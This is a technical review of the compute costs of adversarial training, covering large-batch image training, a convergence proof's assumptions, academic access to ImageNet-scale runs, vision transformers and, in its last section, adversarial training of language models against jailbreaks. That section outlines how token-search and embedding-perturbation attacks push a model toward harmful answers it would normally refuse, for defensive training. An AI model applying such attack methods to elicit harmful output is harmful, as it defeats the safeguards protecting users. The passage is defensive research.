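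Warm-up isn't always enough. When You, Gitman and Ginsburg trained the original AlexNet with a batch size of 4,096, training failed at learning rates above 0.06 even with warm-up. The best accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 58.8% at a batch size of 512. LARS with warm-up raised accuracy to 58.5%. *Large Batch Training Does Not Need Warmup* (2020) proposes a different layerwise rule intended to make warm-up unnecessary.

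Larger batches need more epochs of warm-up, though not necessarily more updates. For a ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs, You, Li and colleagues lengthened the warm-up from 0.3 epochs at batch size 512 to 20 epochs at 32,768. Both amount to about 780 updates. They also raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Clean accuracy fell only from 76.96% to 76.42% across this range, without separate tuning for each batch size.

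Zhang and colleagues used warm-up only for starting learning rates above 0.2. Over five epochs, the rate rose in equal steps from one fifth of its full value to the full value. They describe the warmed-up weights as the starting point for adversarial training, so these five epochs may have been in addition to the usual 30. They don't report which starting rate they chose.

### Was the uncorrected baseline tuned as carefully?

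Zhang and colleagues do not describe any tuning for the large-batch runs without layerwise learning rates. For the small batch, they tried four starting learning rates between 0.01 and 0.2 and chose 0.1. For LAMB, they tried five between 0.01 and 0.4. The linear scaling rule suggests a rate of 0.6 for ordinary gradient descent at a batch size of 3,072, which is above both ranges.

In Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, scaling the learning rate with the batch size removed most of the drop in robustness seen with large batches. If the runs without scaling kept the learning rate at 0.1, much of their drop could have come from weight updates that were too small.

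Besides using layerwise rates, LAMB differs from ordinary gradient descent by using Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. The paper doesn't specify which optimizer the uncorrected runs used, so Adam's rescaling could account for part of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also compared their FGSM version with Xie and colleagues' large-batch gradient descent, and found that their method lost less accuracy as they added computers. They give no tuning details for that comparison either.

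Experiments on ordinary training suggest that tuning could matter a great deal. After a long series of hyperparameter searches, Nado and colleagues matched LARS on ImageNet with standard Nesterov momentum, using a batch size of 32,768 and the same number of updates. Both methods reached a median accuracy of 75.97% over 50 runs. The momentum version needed a different peak learning rate, warm-up curve and regularization. Exempting biases and batch normalization parameters from weight decay mattered greatly for both methods. Nado and colleagues also found that tuned Adam did better than LAMB at pre-training a language model with very large batches.

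In the ImageNet comparison, LARS was less accurate than a momentum run on the training images (78.07% against 78.97%) but about as accurate on new ones. Nado and colleagues suggest that LARS may act more as regularization than as a better way to minimise the loss. Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison for adversarial training.

A large-batch baseline that reuses small-batch settings may also suffer more from imperfect settings than a small-batch run would. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) tested Adam with batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 and found that large batches were much more sensitive to the learning rate and to both $\beta$ values. Similar doubts apply to the batch-size results in *LipShiFT* (2025), which trains an image classifier with provable robustness. Of the five batch sizes tested, 128 gave the best results and 2,048 the worst, but the paper presents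 batch size and learning rate as separate tests.

### The convergence theorem

Zhang and colleagues also proved that their method converges, under certain assumptions. Let $\Psi(\theta)$ be the adversarial training loss over all machines. After $T$ updates with a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \Psi(\theta_t)\|^2 = O\big(T^{-1/2} + \sigma\,(MB)^{-1/2} + q_b + \varepsilon\big)$$

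The left side is the average squared length of the weight gradient, which is zero when the loss has levelled off. The four terms on the right describe separate sources of error:

- **Updates.** The first term shrinks as $T$ grows.
- **Gradient noise.** $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient estimates, $M$ the number of machines and $B$ here the number of examples per machine, so a larger total batch reduces this term.
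- **Compression.** $q_b$ is the smaller of $d/4^b$ and $\sqrt{d}/2^b$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $b$ the number of bits for each gradient entry. For a ResNet-50, it is about 20 with 8 bits and 0.006 with 16.
- **Attack error.** $\varepsilon$ measures how far the attack falls short of the worst case. More updates or machines don't reduce it.

With a fixed number of epochs, a sixfold larger batch multiplies the first term by $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ and divides the second by the same factor. The convergence rate in $T$ matches the standard result for ordinary gradient descent, so the theorem doesn't explain why layerwise learning rates gave better accuracy.

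#### Do the assumptions hold?

The proof assumes that the loss is smooth in the weights and that the gradient estimates are correct on average with limited noise. It also assumes that the attack problem is strongly concave, meaning that the loss curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction as the perturbation changes. This is the most doubtful assumption, and Liu and colleagues also made it in their proof for outdated attacks.

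This can't be true for the ResNet-50 in the experiments. The network uses ReLU activations, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. With the batch normalization statistics held fixed, its logits are piecewise linear in the pixel values. Within one piece, they have the form $A\delta + a$, and the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the perturbation is

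$$A^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)A$$

where $p$ contains the class probabilities. This matrix never gives negative curvature, so within each piece the loss is flat or curves upwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a penalty on the perturbation could justify their assumption, but their experiments used ordinary PGD and FGSM.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the attack problem isn't concave and that PGD reaches only local maxima. These can be far below the worst case. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor attack solution can point the weight update in a misleading direction. Even with an exact attack, if several perturbations are equally harmful, a weight update based on only one of them can increase the worst-case loss, according to work by Latorre and colleagues summarised in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial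 Robustness* (2024).

The clipping limits create a further problem because the full version of the bound divides by $c_l$, which the experiments set to zero, making the bound infinite. The original theorem for LAMB also requires a positive lower limit. The proof could instead use the smallest weight norm during training, provided that no layer's weights approach zero.

Even if every assumption held, a small gradient wouldn't guarantee a low loss, let alone high robust accuracy on new images. During robust overfitting, for example, robust accuracy on new images falls while robustness on the training images keeps improving.

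### Adding training data

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images and spread training over 12 machines. With a total batch of 1,536, a WRN-28-10 reached 89.37% clean accuracy and 58.35% under AutoAttack. Carmon and colleagues' published model, which used the same type of network with small batches, scored 89.69% and 59.53% on the same measures. When FGSM was the training attack, the large-batch model reached 57.65% under AutoAttack.

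Zhang and colleagues argue that extra data makes up for the loss of updates. If an epoch covers all 550,000 images, 100 epochs provide about 36,000 updates instead of 3,300, which supports their argument, but training also takes eleven times as much computation. Their comparison can't isolate the benefit of the data, because the small-batch model also used extra images and they report no large-batch run without them.

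Layerwise rates may not have been essential here either. Gowal and colleagues reached a similar 58.41% with extra data, a batch of 1,024 and a scaled-up ordinary learning rate, although they trained for longer and tested with a different set of attacks.

They may matter more for much larger batches. Zhang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with a batch size of 24,576 and layerwise rates, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 45.23%. They published no small-batch result for this network, so it isn't clear how much of the lower accuracy comes from the batch size and how much from the smaller network.

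### Training longer or keeping the batch small

The simplest way to replace missing updates is to train for more epochs. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, eliminated the accuracy gap in ordinary training by giving large batches as many updates as small ones and adjusting the learning rate. You, Gitman and Ginsburg used LARS at a batch size of 32,000 and found that doubling the training from 100 to 200 epochs raised accuracy from 57.8% to 59.9%, close to the small-batch result of 60.2%.

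*Revisiting Small Batch Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that matching the number of updates makes total computation grow in proportion to the batch size. In the ImageNet experiment, matching the small-batch run's updates would take 180 epochs. At the measured speed, PGD training would last about 98 hours on 36 GPUs, while the small-batch run took 50 hours on six. A smaller increase, to 45 epochs, could still be worthwhile. It would take about 25 hours and provide 18,800 updates, but Zhang and colleagues didn't report any longer runs.

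Xie and Yuille's ImageNet results suggest that a moderate number of updates may be enough. Robust accuracy changed little even at their largest batch size, where training ran for about 17,000 updates, compared with 12,500 for Zhang and colleagues. The two experiments used different networks and attacks, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Longer training also requires held-out images to decide when to stop, because of robust overfitting.

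A lab can also add GPUs without enlarging the batch. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, kept the total batch at 256 when they moved from two GPUs to eight. Seven-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 then took 3.0 hours instead of 9.1, with the same number of updates and no need for new learning rates.

Whether keeping the batch small works with more machines depends largely on the network between them. If Zhang and colleagues had kept a batch of 512 on six computers, they would have needed six times as many gradient exchanges per epoch. On their slow network, an epoch of PGD training would have taken about 6,450 seconds, longer than the 6,022 seconds on one computer. On their fast network, it would have taken about 1,150 seconds if the GPUs had stayed equally efficient with only 14 images each. The GPUs would probably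 have lost some efficiency, but even a fourfold speedup would have come without the large-batch problem.

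## What did these speedups let university labs train?

By 2020, a university lab could train a moderately robust ImageNet classifier in half a day on one machine with four consumer GPUs. Projects in 2018 and 2019 had used 53 to 128 data-centre GPUs for two to six days, although they aimed for robustness to much larger perturbations. Most of the saving came from making fewer passes over the data and training against smaller perturbations, and little came from faster hardware. University groups later trained some of the most robust ImageNet models, but they used far more computing power than one workstation provides. No study appears to have measured how many labs the speedups helped.

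### Early runs on large clusters

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio used 50 machines to bring adversarial training to ImageNet. Each machine processed 32 images per update, half of them adversarial. The attack took one step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, with a radius drawn at random up to 16/255. A run lasted about 150,000 updates, or 187 passes over the dataset.

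The network then classified 73.9% of images correctly under the same one-step attack at 16/255, close to its clean accuracy of 77.6%. When Kurakin and colleagues split the attack into 20 small steps, accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. They also trained on multi-step attacks, which took more computation but produced no robustness.

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow trained against PGD on ImageNet with 53 P100 GPUs, three of them spares. Training took about six days, or 7,600 GPU-hours. Their version of PGD training reached only 3.9% accuracy under attacks of up to 16/255. Adding a penalty for differences between the logits of a clean image and its attacked copy raised this to 27.9%. But Wong and colleagues list this method among the defences that stronger attacks later defeated, so the 27.9% overstates its robustness.

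Both Google teams mixed clean and adversarial images in each batch. The batch normalization problem that Xie and Yuille later identified may partly explain the weak results.

Xie and colleagues did much better in 2019 with 30 attack steps and 128 GPUs. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) copied their set-up but chose a separate radius for each image. Its largest network, a ResNet-152, trained for 94 hours on 128 V100s, or about 12,000 GPU-hours.

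### ImageNet on one workstation

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) that only labs with hundreds of GPUs had been able to do adversarial training on ImageNet, a slight exaggeration, since their own examples used 53 and 128. Their "free" method trained a ResNet-50 in under 50 hours on four P100 GPUs and reached 43.4% robust accuracy at a radius of 2/255.

At 4/255, "free" training of a ResNet-50 reached 31.8% robust accuracy in 50 hours, while two-step PGD reached 36.3% in 174 hours. "Free" training of a larger network, ResNet-152, closed most of that gap, reaching 36.0% in roughly 120 hours, about 2.4 times as long as the ResNet-50 took.

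Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also became more accessible. Shafahi and colleagues trained a wide network in 785 minutes using eight repeats per batch, compared with 5,418 minutes for seven-step PGD. Robust accuracy was slightly higher, at 46.2% against 45.3%. A student with one GPU could therefore get a result overnight instead of in almost four days.

Two later projects moved ImageNet training to consumer GPUs. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) used fewer attack steps by reusing perturbations from earlier epochs. Training took 97 hours on one RTX 2080 Ti and reached 43.5% robust accuracy at 2/255. In 2020, Wong and colleagues reached almost the same robust and clean accuracy in 12.14 hours on four of these cards, or 48.6 GPU-hours.

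University groups then trained newer networks on larger machines. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, used Google's TPUs. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, used eight A100 GPUs. The table lists these runs with the earlier ones. An asterisk marks results that are not comparable with any other row.

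| Year | Run | Institutions | Hardware | Hours | GPU-hours | Radius | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Kurakin and colleagues | Google Brain, OpenAI | 50 machines | 150,000 updates | – | 16/255 | 1.5%*, targeted multi-step attack |
| 2018 | Kannan and colleagues | Google Brain | 53 P100s | about 144 | about 7,600 | 16/255 | 27.9%*, targeted attacks, later defeated |
| 2019 | Xie and colleagues, plain ResNet-152 | Johns Hopkins, Facebook | 128 V100s | about 52 | about 6,700 | 16/255 | 39.2%*, targeted PGD |
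| 2019 | Shafahi and colleagues | Maryland, US Naval Academy, Cornell | 4 P100s | under 50 | under 200 | 2/255 | 43.4%, PGD |
| 2019 | Shafahi and colleagues | as above | 4 P100s | 50.3 | 201 | 4/255 | 31.8%, PGD |
| 2020 | Wong and colleagues | Carnegie Mellon, Bosch | 4 RTX 2080 Tis | 12.14 | 48.6 | 2/255 | 43.43%, PGD |
| 2020 | Wong and colleagues | as above | 4 RTX 2080 Tis | 12.14 | 48.6 | 4/255 | 30.18%, PGD |
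| 2022 | Debenedetti and colleagues, small model | ETH Zurich, Princeton, EPFL | 64 TPUv4 cores | 19.5 | 1,248 core-hours | 4/255 | 41.78%, AutoAttack |
| 2022 | Debenedetti and colleagues, large model | as above | 64 TPUv4 cores | 39 | 2,496 core-hours | 4/255 | 47.60%, AutoAttack |
| 2023 | Singh and colleagues, best model | Tübingen | 8 A100s | – | about 20,000 for the whole project | 4/255 | 56.28%, AutoAttack |

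Even the unmarked results can be compared only at the same radius. The 2022 and 2023 models would score higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, and a TPU core-hour is not equivalent to a GPU-hour.

The training times for the 2022 models may not come from the same runs as the accuracies. Debenedetti and colleagues timed all three sizes of their network on 64 cores, but ran most of their experiments on eight older cores. They also trained the large model twice, reaching 43.78% accuracy with one-step training and 47.60% with two-step training, and they do not specify which run took 39 hours.

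### Hardware, schedules and easier targets

The two runs at 2/255 are the most directly comparable, because Wong and colleagues reran the "free" code on their own machine. In single precision it took 52.2 hours, slightly longer than Shafahi and colleagues reported for four P100s. The newer cards therefore brought no speedup apart from the modest gain from half precision.

Most of the remaining gain came from reaching the same robust accuracy in far fewer updates, with the help of the schedule and image resizing. Each FGSM update takes more computation than a "free" one, so the attack itself does not explain the gain. Clean accuracy fell from 64.4% to 60.9% with the 2020 recipe.

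The one-step attack matters more when compared with seven-step PGD, which takes about four times as long per epoch. If 15 epochs were enough for PGD too, training on the same four cards would take about 49 hours. That would still be practical for a university lab, so labs might have gained much of this access without a one-step attack.

The fall in GPU-hours since the 128-GPU run came entirely from reducing the arithmetic, not from faster hardware. The 2020 run trained for 15 epochs instead of 110, made 2 passes per update instead of 31, and used a network that needs a little over a third of the arithmetic. Ignoring differences in image size, these changes reduced the arithmetic roughly 300-fold. GPU-hours fell only 138-fold, so each consumer card did less than half as much arithmetic per hour as a V100 did in the earlier run.

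The two runs also had very different goals, since Xie and colleagues used targeted attacks and a radius eight times the smaller one used in 2020. A small radius makes one-step training more likely to work. Kurakin and colleagues found almost no robustness to multi-step attacks after one-step training with perturbations of up to 16/255. They also discovered a related failure they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so a network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation and become more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.

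When Debenedetti and colleagues raised the radius from 4/255 to 8/255, they saw strong label leaking even with random starts, and they switched to two attack steps to stop it. The 12-hour result therefore shows that a lab could study ImageNet robustness at a smaller radius, not that a workstation could have matched the earlier cluster runs in half a day. The smaller radius was enough for many research questions.

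### What university groups did next

Debenedetti and colleagues provide direct evidence that later academic work used the faster methods. They trained most of their models using FGSM from a random start, citing Wong and colleagues. They worked with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. Their main finding was that heavy data augmentation, a standard part of training these networks, hurt robustness. Using lighter augmentation and stronger weight decay, and gradually increasing the radius, raised the small model's AutoAttack accuracy from 28.70% to 41.78%.

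The large model's 47.60% was 9.5 points above the leading ImageNet entry on RobustBench at the time, which had 38.14%. A year later, Singh and colleagues reached 56.28% with a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. A concurrent project reached 56.16%, a difference of six images in the 5,000-image test set.

University groups used these speedups to train larger networks and to train for longer. The next table lists the estimated arithmetic in each run, calculated by multiplying the number of passes per training image by the operations needed for one pass. The estimates ignore changes in image size and any ordinary training done before the adversarial training. The perturbation radius is 4/255 throughout, and every accuracy except the first was measured with AutoAttack.

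| Model | Epochs | Attack steps | Passes per image | Arithmetic, relative to the 2020 run | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 15 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 30.18% (PGD) |
| Singh and colleagues, small ConvNeXt | 50 | 2 | 150 | 5.5 | 46.5% |
| Debenedetti and colleagues, small transformer | 110 | 1 | 220 | 9 | 41.78% |
| Singh and colleagues, large ConvNeXt | 50 | 2 | 150 | 19 | 54.34% |
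| Debenedetti and colleagues, large transformer | 110 | 2 | 330 | 51 | 47.60% |
| Singh and colleagues, best model | 250 | 3 | 1,000 | 130 | 56.28% |

Better training recipes helped as much as more computation did. The small ConvNeXt nearly matched the large transformer with about a ninth of the arithmetic. If its training ran as efficiently as the ResNet-50's did on RTX 2080 Ti cards, it would take about 270 GPU-hours, or just under three days on four cards. Going from 54.34% to 56.28% with the large ConvNeXt took nearly seven times as much arithmetic.

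Public checkpoints (files of trained weights) account for part of this efficiency. Singh and colleagues started adversarial training from ordinary ImageNet models instead of random weights, which raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points, depending on the network. It also let them use heavy augmentation, which had made a ConvNeXt fail when training started from random weights. This conflicts with the advice to keep augmentation light, possibly because the starting point was different.

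Starting from robust checkpoints saves even more training on small datasets. Debenedetti and colleagues trained their small transformer on CIFAR-10 from scratch for 300 epochs and reached 39.49% accuracy under AutoAttack. Starting from their robust ImageNet weights, they reached 56.14% after 20 epochs. They released these weights, so other labs can do the short second stage without repeating the ImageNet training. They also used other researchers' published ResNet-50 as their baseline because it was better than their own.

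Access to weights also determines which models other groups can examine. Singh and colleagues tested many published models against kinds of perturbation the models had not been trained on. They could not test the previously most robust ImageNet model, a large transformer with 53.5% AutoAttack accuracy, because its weights were unavailable.

### The gap that remained

A research project can use much more compute than its final training run. Singh and colleagues used around 20,000 GPU-hours in total, equivalent to running all eight of their A100s continuously for 104 days. Their limited budget still kept them from testing other modern architectures, and they considered it infeasible to fully compare designs for the large model's first layers.

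Debenedetti and colleagues worked around similar limits. They developed their recipe by training 32 models on 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because a search on the full dataset would have taken too long. Google supplied their TPUs through a programme that gives researchers free computing time. Their GPU budget was too small for 160 evaluations of attack strength, so they ran those on TPUs too. Their success shows what academics could do with donated hardware rather than what a typical department could afford.

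Smaller set-ups remained useful. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) used two V100s for its ImageNet experiments and one for CIFAR. On CIFAR-100 at 4/255, training a wide network with ten-step PGD took 8.6 hours and gave 43.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper's one-step method took 1.7 hours and gave 41.3%. A lab using the one-step method could try five ideas in the time of one PGD run, though the two-point loss in accuracy is large enough to hide a small improvement.

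Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark suggests that small-scale research is still feasible, since even PGD training on CIFAR-10 took under two hours per run. Groups with more hardware have run far larger experiments, such as the 2024 scaling study.

The documented effects are therefore fairly narrow. Researchers trained ImageNet models on single workstations, a later academic group adopted the one-step attack, and others reused public weights. The speedups may also have brought many more labs into the field, but better GPUs, donated computing time and public checkpoints arrived over the same years. Comparing the hardware reported in university papers before and after 2020, at the same perturbation radius and level of robustness, would help to separate these causes.

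## Do the same techniques work for transformers and language models?

Most of the techniques also work for vision transformers. For example, starting training on small images helped a network with a billion parameters reach 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet. One-step attacks are less dependable with these models. For language models, perturbing the vectors that represent words, instead of searching over the words themselves, saved the most computation, reducing the amount needed for training by a factor of more than a hundred. Hardly anyone has repeated the experiments on batch size and precision with either kind of model.

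### What changes with a transformer

A transformer processes its input as tokens, which are image patches or pieces of words, and combines information from them in attention layers. Most of the earlier results came from convolutional networks with batch normalization. Transformers normally use layer normalization instead, which rescales each token's activations using that token's own mean and variance. The output for one image therefore doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, which avoids the problems that batch statistics cause in distributed attacks.

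The usual optimizer is AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights. Large runs commonly combine it with warm-up, batches of a thousand or more and, on recent hardware, BF16. The argument for the linear scaling rule is based on plain gradient descent, so it doesn't transfer directly to Adam, which rescales each update.

AdamW isn't always the better choice for robustness. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The experiments used ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, and Swin-B, which restricts attention to small windows of the image. Both networks started from ordinary ImageNet weights and trained for 40 epochs against ten-step PGD at 8/255. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack.

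| Optimizer and schedule | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B, Imagenette | Swin-B, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, cyclic | 46.16% | 45.20% | 66.80% | 72.40% |
| AdamW, piecewise | 46.76% | 10.00% | 59.40% | 10.00% |
| SGD, cyclic | 48.91% | 45.46% | 66.60% | 74.40% |
| SGD, piecewise | 49.06% | 46.89% | 67.00% | 74.60% |

SGD with piecewise decay came first in every column, as it had for convolutional networks. Its lead over SGD with a cyclic schedule was at most 1.4 points. AdamW generally did better with the cyclic schedule, and with piecewise decay Swin-B scored 10%, no better than guessing. Mo and colleagues used one starting learning rate for AdamW, so tuning that rate might close some of the gap.

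Gradient clipping mattered more than the optimizer. It shortens the weight gradient to a fixed length, here 1, whenever the gradient is longer. Without it, the gradients of ViT-B exploded at the start of training and the network stayed at 10% accuracy on both datasets. Convolutional networks hardly needed clipping. In FP16, the program has to divide the gradients by the loss scale before clipping them, or they will be thousands of times too long.

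### Batches of 4,096 images

In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) trained a ViT-B on ImageNet from random weights for 300 epochs, using AdamW, a batch size of 4,096 and two-step PGD attacks at 4/255. They scaled a base learning rate of 0.0001 linearly with batch size, which gives a peak of 0.0016 if the reference batch is the usual 256. The learning rate rose for 20 epochs and then decayed on a cosine schedule.

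Rebuffi and colleagues' model reached 56.19% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD and 54.15% under AutoAttack combined with a further attack. The latter was 6.55 points above the 47.60% of Debenedetti and colleagues. Rebuffi and colleagues used heavy data augmentation, which the earlier work had advised against.

Even with the large batch, the 300 epochs gave about 94,000 updates, more than seven times as many as in Zhang and colleagues' large-batch ImageNet run. The result therefore shows that training with a batch of 4,096 can produce high robustness if it is long enough. A smaller batch might have done better, but Rebuffi and colleagues report no ImageNet runs at other batch sizes.

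They also trained networks on clean and adversarial images together, with a small set of separate parameters for each kind. Networks trained with two one-step attacks, including FGSM with a random start, ended at 0% robust accuracy, while those trained with two-step PGD reached 49.87% and those trained with five-step PGD reached 50.27%. Debenedetti and colleagues had trained transformers with one-step attacks at the same radius, so one-step training doesn't always fail. Training on mixed images may have made failure more likely.

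The same experiments cast doubt on Xie and Yuille's explanation that, in convolutional networks, shared batch statistics cause the loss of robustness when training mixes clean and adversarial images. Xie and Yuille had found that group normalization avoided the loss, but when Rebuffi and colleagues repeated the test on a ResNet-50 with untargeted attacks, group and layer normalization both failed. They suspect that the earlier targeted attack was too weak to reveal the failure. Sharing the statistics did no harm as long as clean and adversarial images had separate learned scales and offsets. A ViT-B with no separate parameters also ended at 0% robust accuracy, so switching to a network without batch normalization doesn't make mixed batches safe.

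### Dropping image patches

A transformer layer that processes $p$ tokens, each a vector of $d$ numbers, takes about

$$12pd^2 + 2p^2d$$

multiplications. The second term comes from comparing every token with every other. For a ViT-B, $d$ is 768, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches, so the second term is only about 4% of the total. Halving the number of patches therefore roughly halves the computation.

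In *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022), Wu, Gu and colleagues used this to speed up FGSM training. They first trained nineteen transformers with Wong and colleagues' method at a radius of 2/255. The transformers were more robust than ResNets but much slower to train, and larger ones were sometimes less robust than smaller ones from the same family. Training could also be unstable, with accuracy occasionally dropping to zero in three repeated runs of one setting.

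At each layer, the method removes the tenth of the remaining patches that receive the least attention from the others, so the last layer of a 12-layer network processes only 31% of the patches. Testing uses all the patches. The table gives results for ViT-B after 300 epochs on eight A100 GPUs with a batch size of 1,024. Robust accuracy is measured under 100-step PGD.

| Patches used in training | Hours | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
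|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86 | 50.06% | 33.39% |
| Random 40% dropped from the input | 55 | 36.81% | 30.01% |
| Least-attended dropped at each layer | 56 | 51.11% | 34.78% |

Attention-guided patch dropping saved about 240 GPU-hours without reducing robustness. It probably works because the dropped patches are mostly background, so the input gradients for the main object stay accurate. Dropping patches also made FGSM training more stable.

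Wu and colleagues developed this method partly because they thought vision transformers could not use variable-resolution training, the progressive resizing that had roughly halved Wong and colleagues' training time on ImageNet. They did not report testing this, and later work contradicts them for the standard vision transformer design.

### A billion parameters and a billion images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, built their whole method around resizing. Training has two stages:

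1. In pre-training, the network sees a very large number of small images, 112 or 84 pixels wide, under attacks of one or two steps.
2. In fine-tuning, it sees far fewer images at 224 pixels, under three-step PGD. The largest models then train briefly at 336 pixels.

With 16-pixel patches, a 112-pixel image has 49 patches instead of 196, so each pass takes a quarter of the computation. Using one attack step instead of three halves the computation again. Each pre-training image therefore takes about an eighth of the computation of a fine-tuning image.

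To compare ways of shrinking the input, they trained a ViT-B on ImageNet for 200 epochs and then fine-tuned it for 20. They measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 4/255.

| Input in pre-training | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, 224 pixels | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Resized to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Resized to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
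| One block, a quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Random quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Resizing lost less accuracy than masking, presumably because a small image still shows the whole scene. Wang and colleagues did not test attention-guided dropping. But resizing failed on Swin transformers, whose last layers reduce a 112-pixel image to a 3 by 3 grid, smaller than the 7 by 7 attention window.

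Weak attacks early in training barely reduce robustness, which was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% with one, two and three attack steps in pre-training. The number of steps in fine-tuning mattered more, with robustness of 50.6% for one step and 52.5% for three. Without fine-tuning, the 112-pixel model reached only 39.3%, and using the same computation for longer pre-training was much less effective than fine-tuning.

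Images from the web come with captions instead of class labels, so Wang and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They kept its text encoder fixed and trained the image network to match each image with its own caption rather than the others in the batch. The loss also compares each caption with all the images, so attacks on different images are no longer independent. Comparing across all machines requires them to exchange image vectors at every attack step, though the vectors are far smaller than weight gradients. A larger batch also makes the task harder because it adds more wrong captions.

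The next table shows the results of enlarging the network, the data and the training run. All the models trained on ImageNet as well as the data listed, and robust accuracy is again measured under 20-step PGD.

| Network | Added data | Images seen in pre-training | Relative compute | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 256 million | 0.3 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 1 | 54.7% |
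| ViT-H | None | 256 million | 3.4 | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 2 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 4.8 | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 5.2 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 23 | 68.2% |

With training on ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the computation but raised robustness by only 0.2 points. More varied data raised robustness by 1.4 points without extra computation, and the larger network then became worthwhile.

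The largest model, ViT-g, has 1.013 billion parameters. It was trained on 5.12 billion samples at 84 pixels from DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion image–caption pairs, then on 38.4 million at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336. Its accuracy was 83.9% on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, and the latter was 11.4 points above the previous best, a Swin-L. It also reached 70.4% against perturbations limited by Euclidean length, which were not used in its training.

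This took about 12 times the computation of the Swin-L. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-resolution images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times the computation they used. That estimate fits training at 336 pixels, while the patch counts suggest a factor of about nine at 224 pixels.

The paper gives no batch size, number format or chip count for this run. It describes training at this scale as taking thousands of TPU- or GPU-days, and acknowledges computing support from Google's TPU Research Cloud. The weights of the two largest models are public in UCSC-VLAA's code repository, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), so other groups can at least repeat the attacks in different precisions.

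More recent vision research has addressed different questions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares attack success across many vision models trained on datasets from ImageNet to web collections such as DFN-5B. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) aims to make vision-language models robust on classes they were never explicitly trained to recognise. Its released models were fine-tuned from CLIP on only one million image–caption pairs.

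### Why searching over tokens is slow

Adversarial training of language models usually targets jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a harmful answer that the model would normally refuse. An attack on an image can change every pixel slightly in one gradient step, but an attack on a prompt has to replace whole tokens. It uses the gradient to choose replacements that might help, tests many of them with separate forward passes, keeps the best and repeats the process.

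A GPU can test the candidates for one prompt in parallel, but those candidates take up space that could have held other training examples. The rounds must still run in sequence, as PGD steps do, and each round needs hundreds of forward passes, while a PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass.

Continuous attacks avoid the search by directly perturbing embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a language model's first layer produces from tokens. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) uses PGD to move the embeddings in the direction that makes a particular harmful answer more likely. The attack updates every example in the batch in parallel, using the forward and backward passes that training software already provides. The training step then makes the harmful answer less likely and a refusal more likely. The perturbed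 vectors usually match no real token, so robustness to them may not carry over to real text.

### Compute for token search and continuous attacks

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, which trains a language model against token-search attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues compared R2D2's cost with that of their own two continuous methods, CAT and CAPO. CAT mixes attacked prompts with ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. CAPO instead penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. The table counts forward and backward passes separately, and the times are for a seven-billion-parameter model on one A100.

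| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Batch size | 256 | 64 | 64 |
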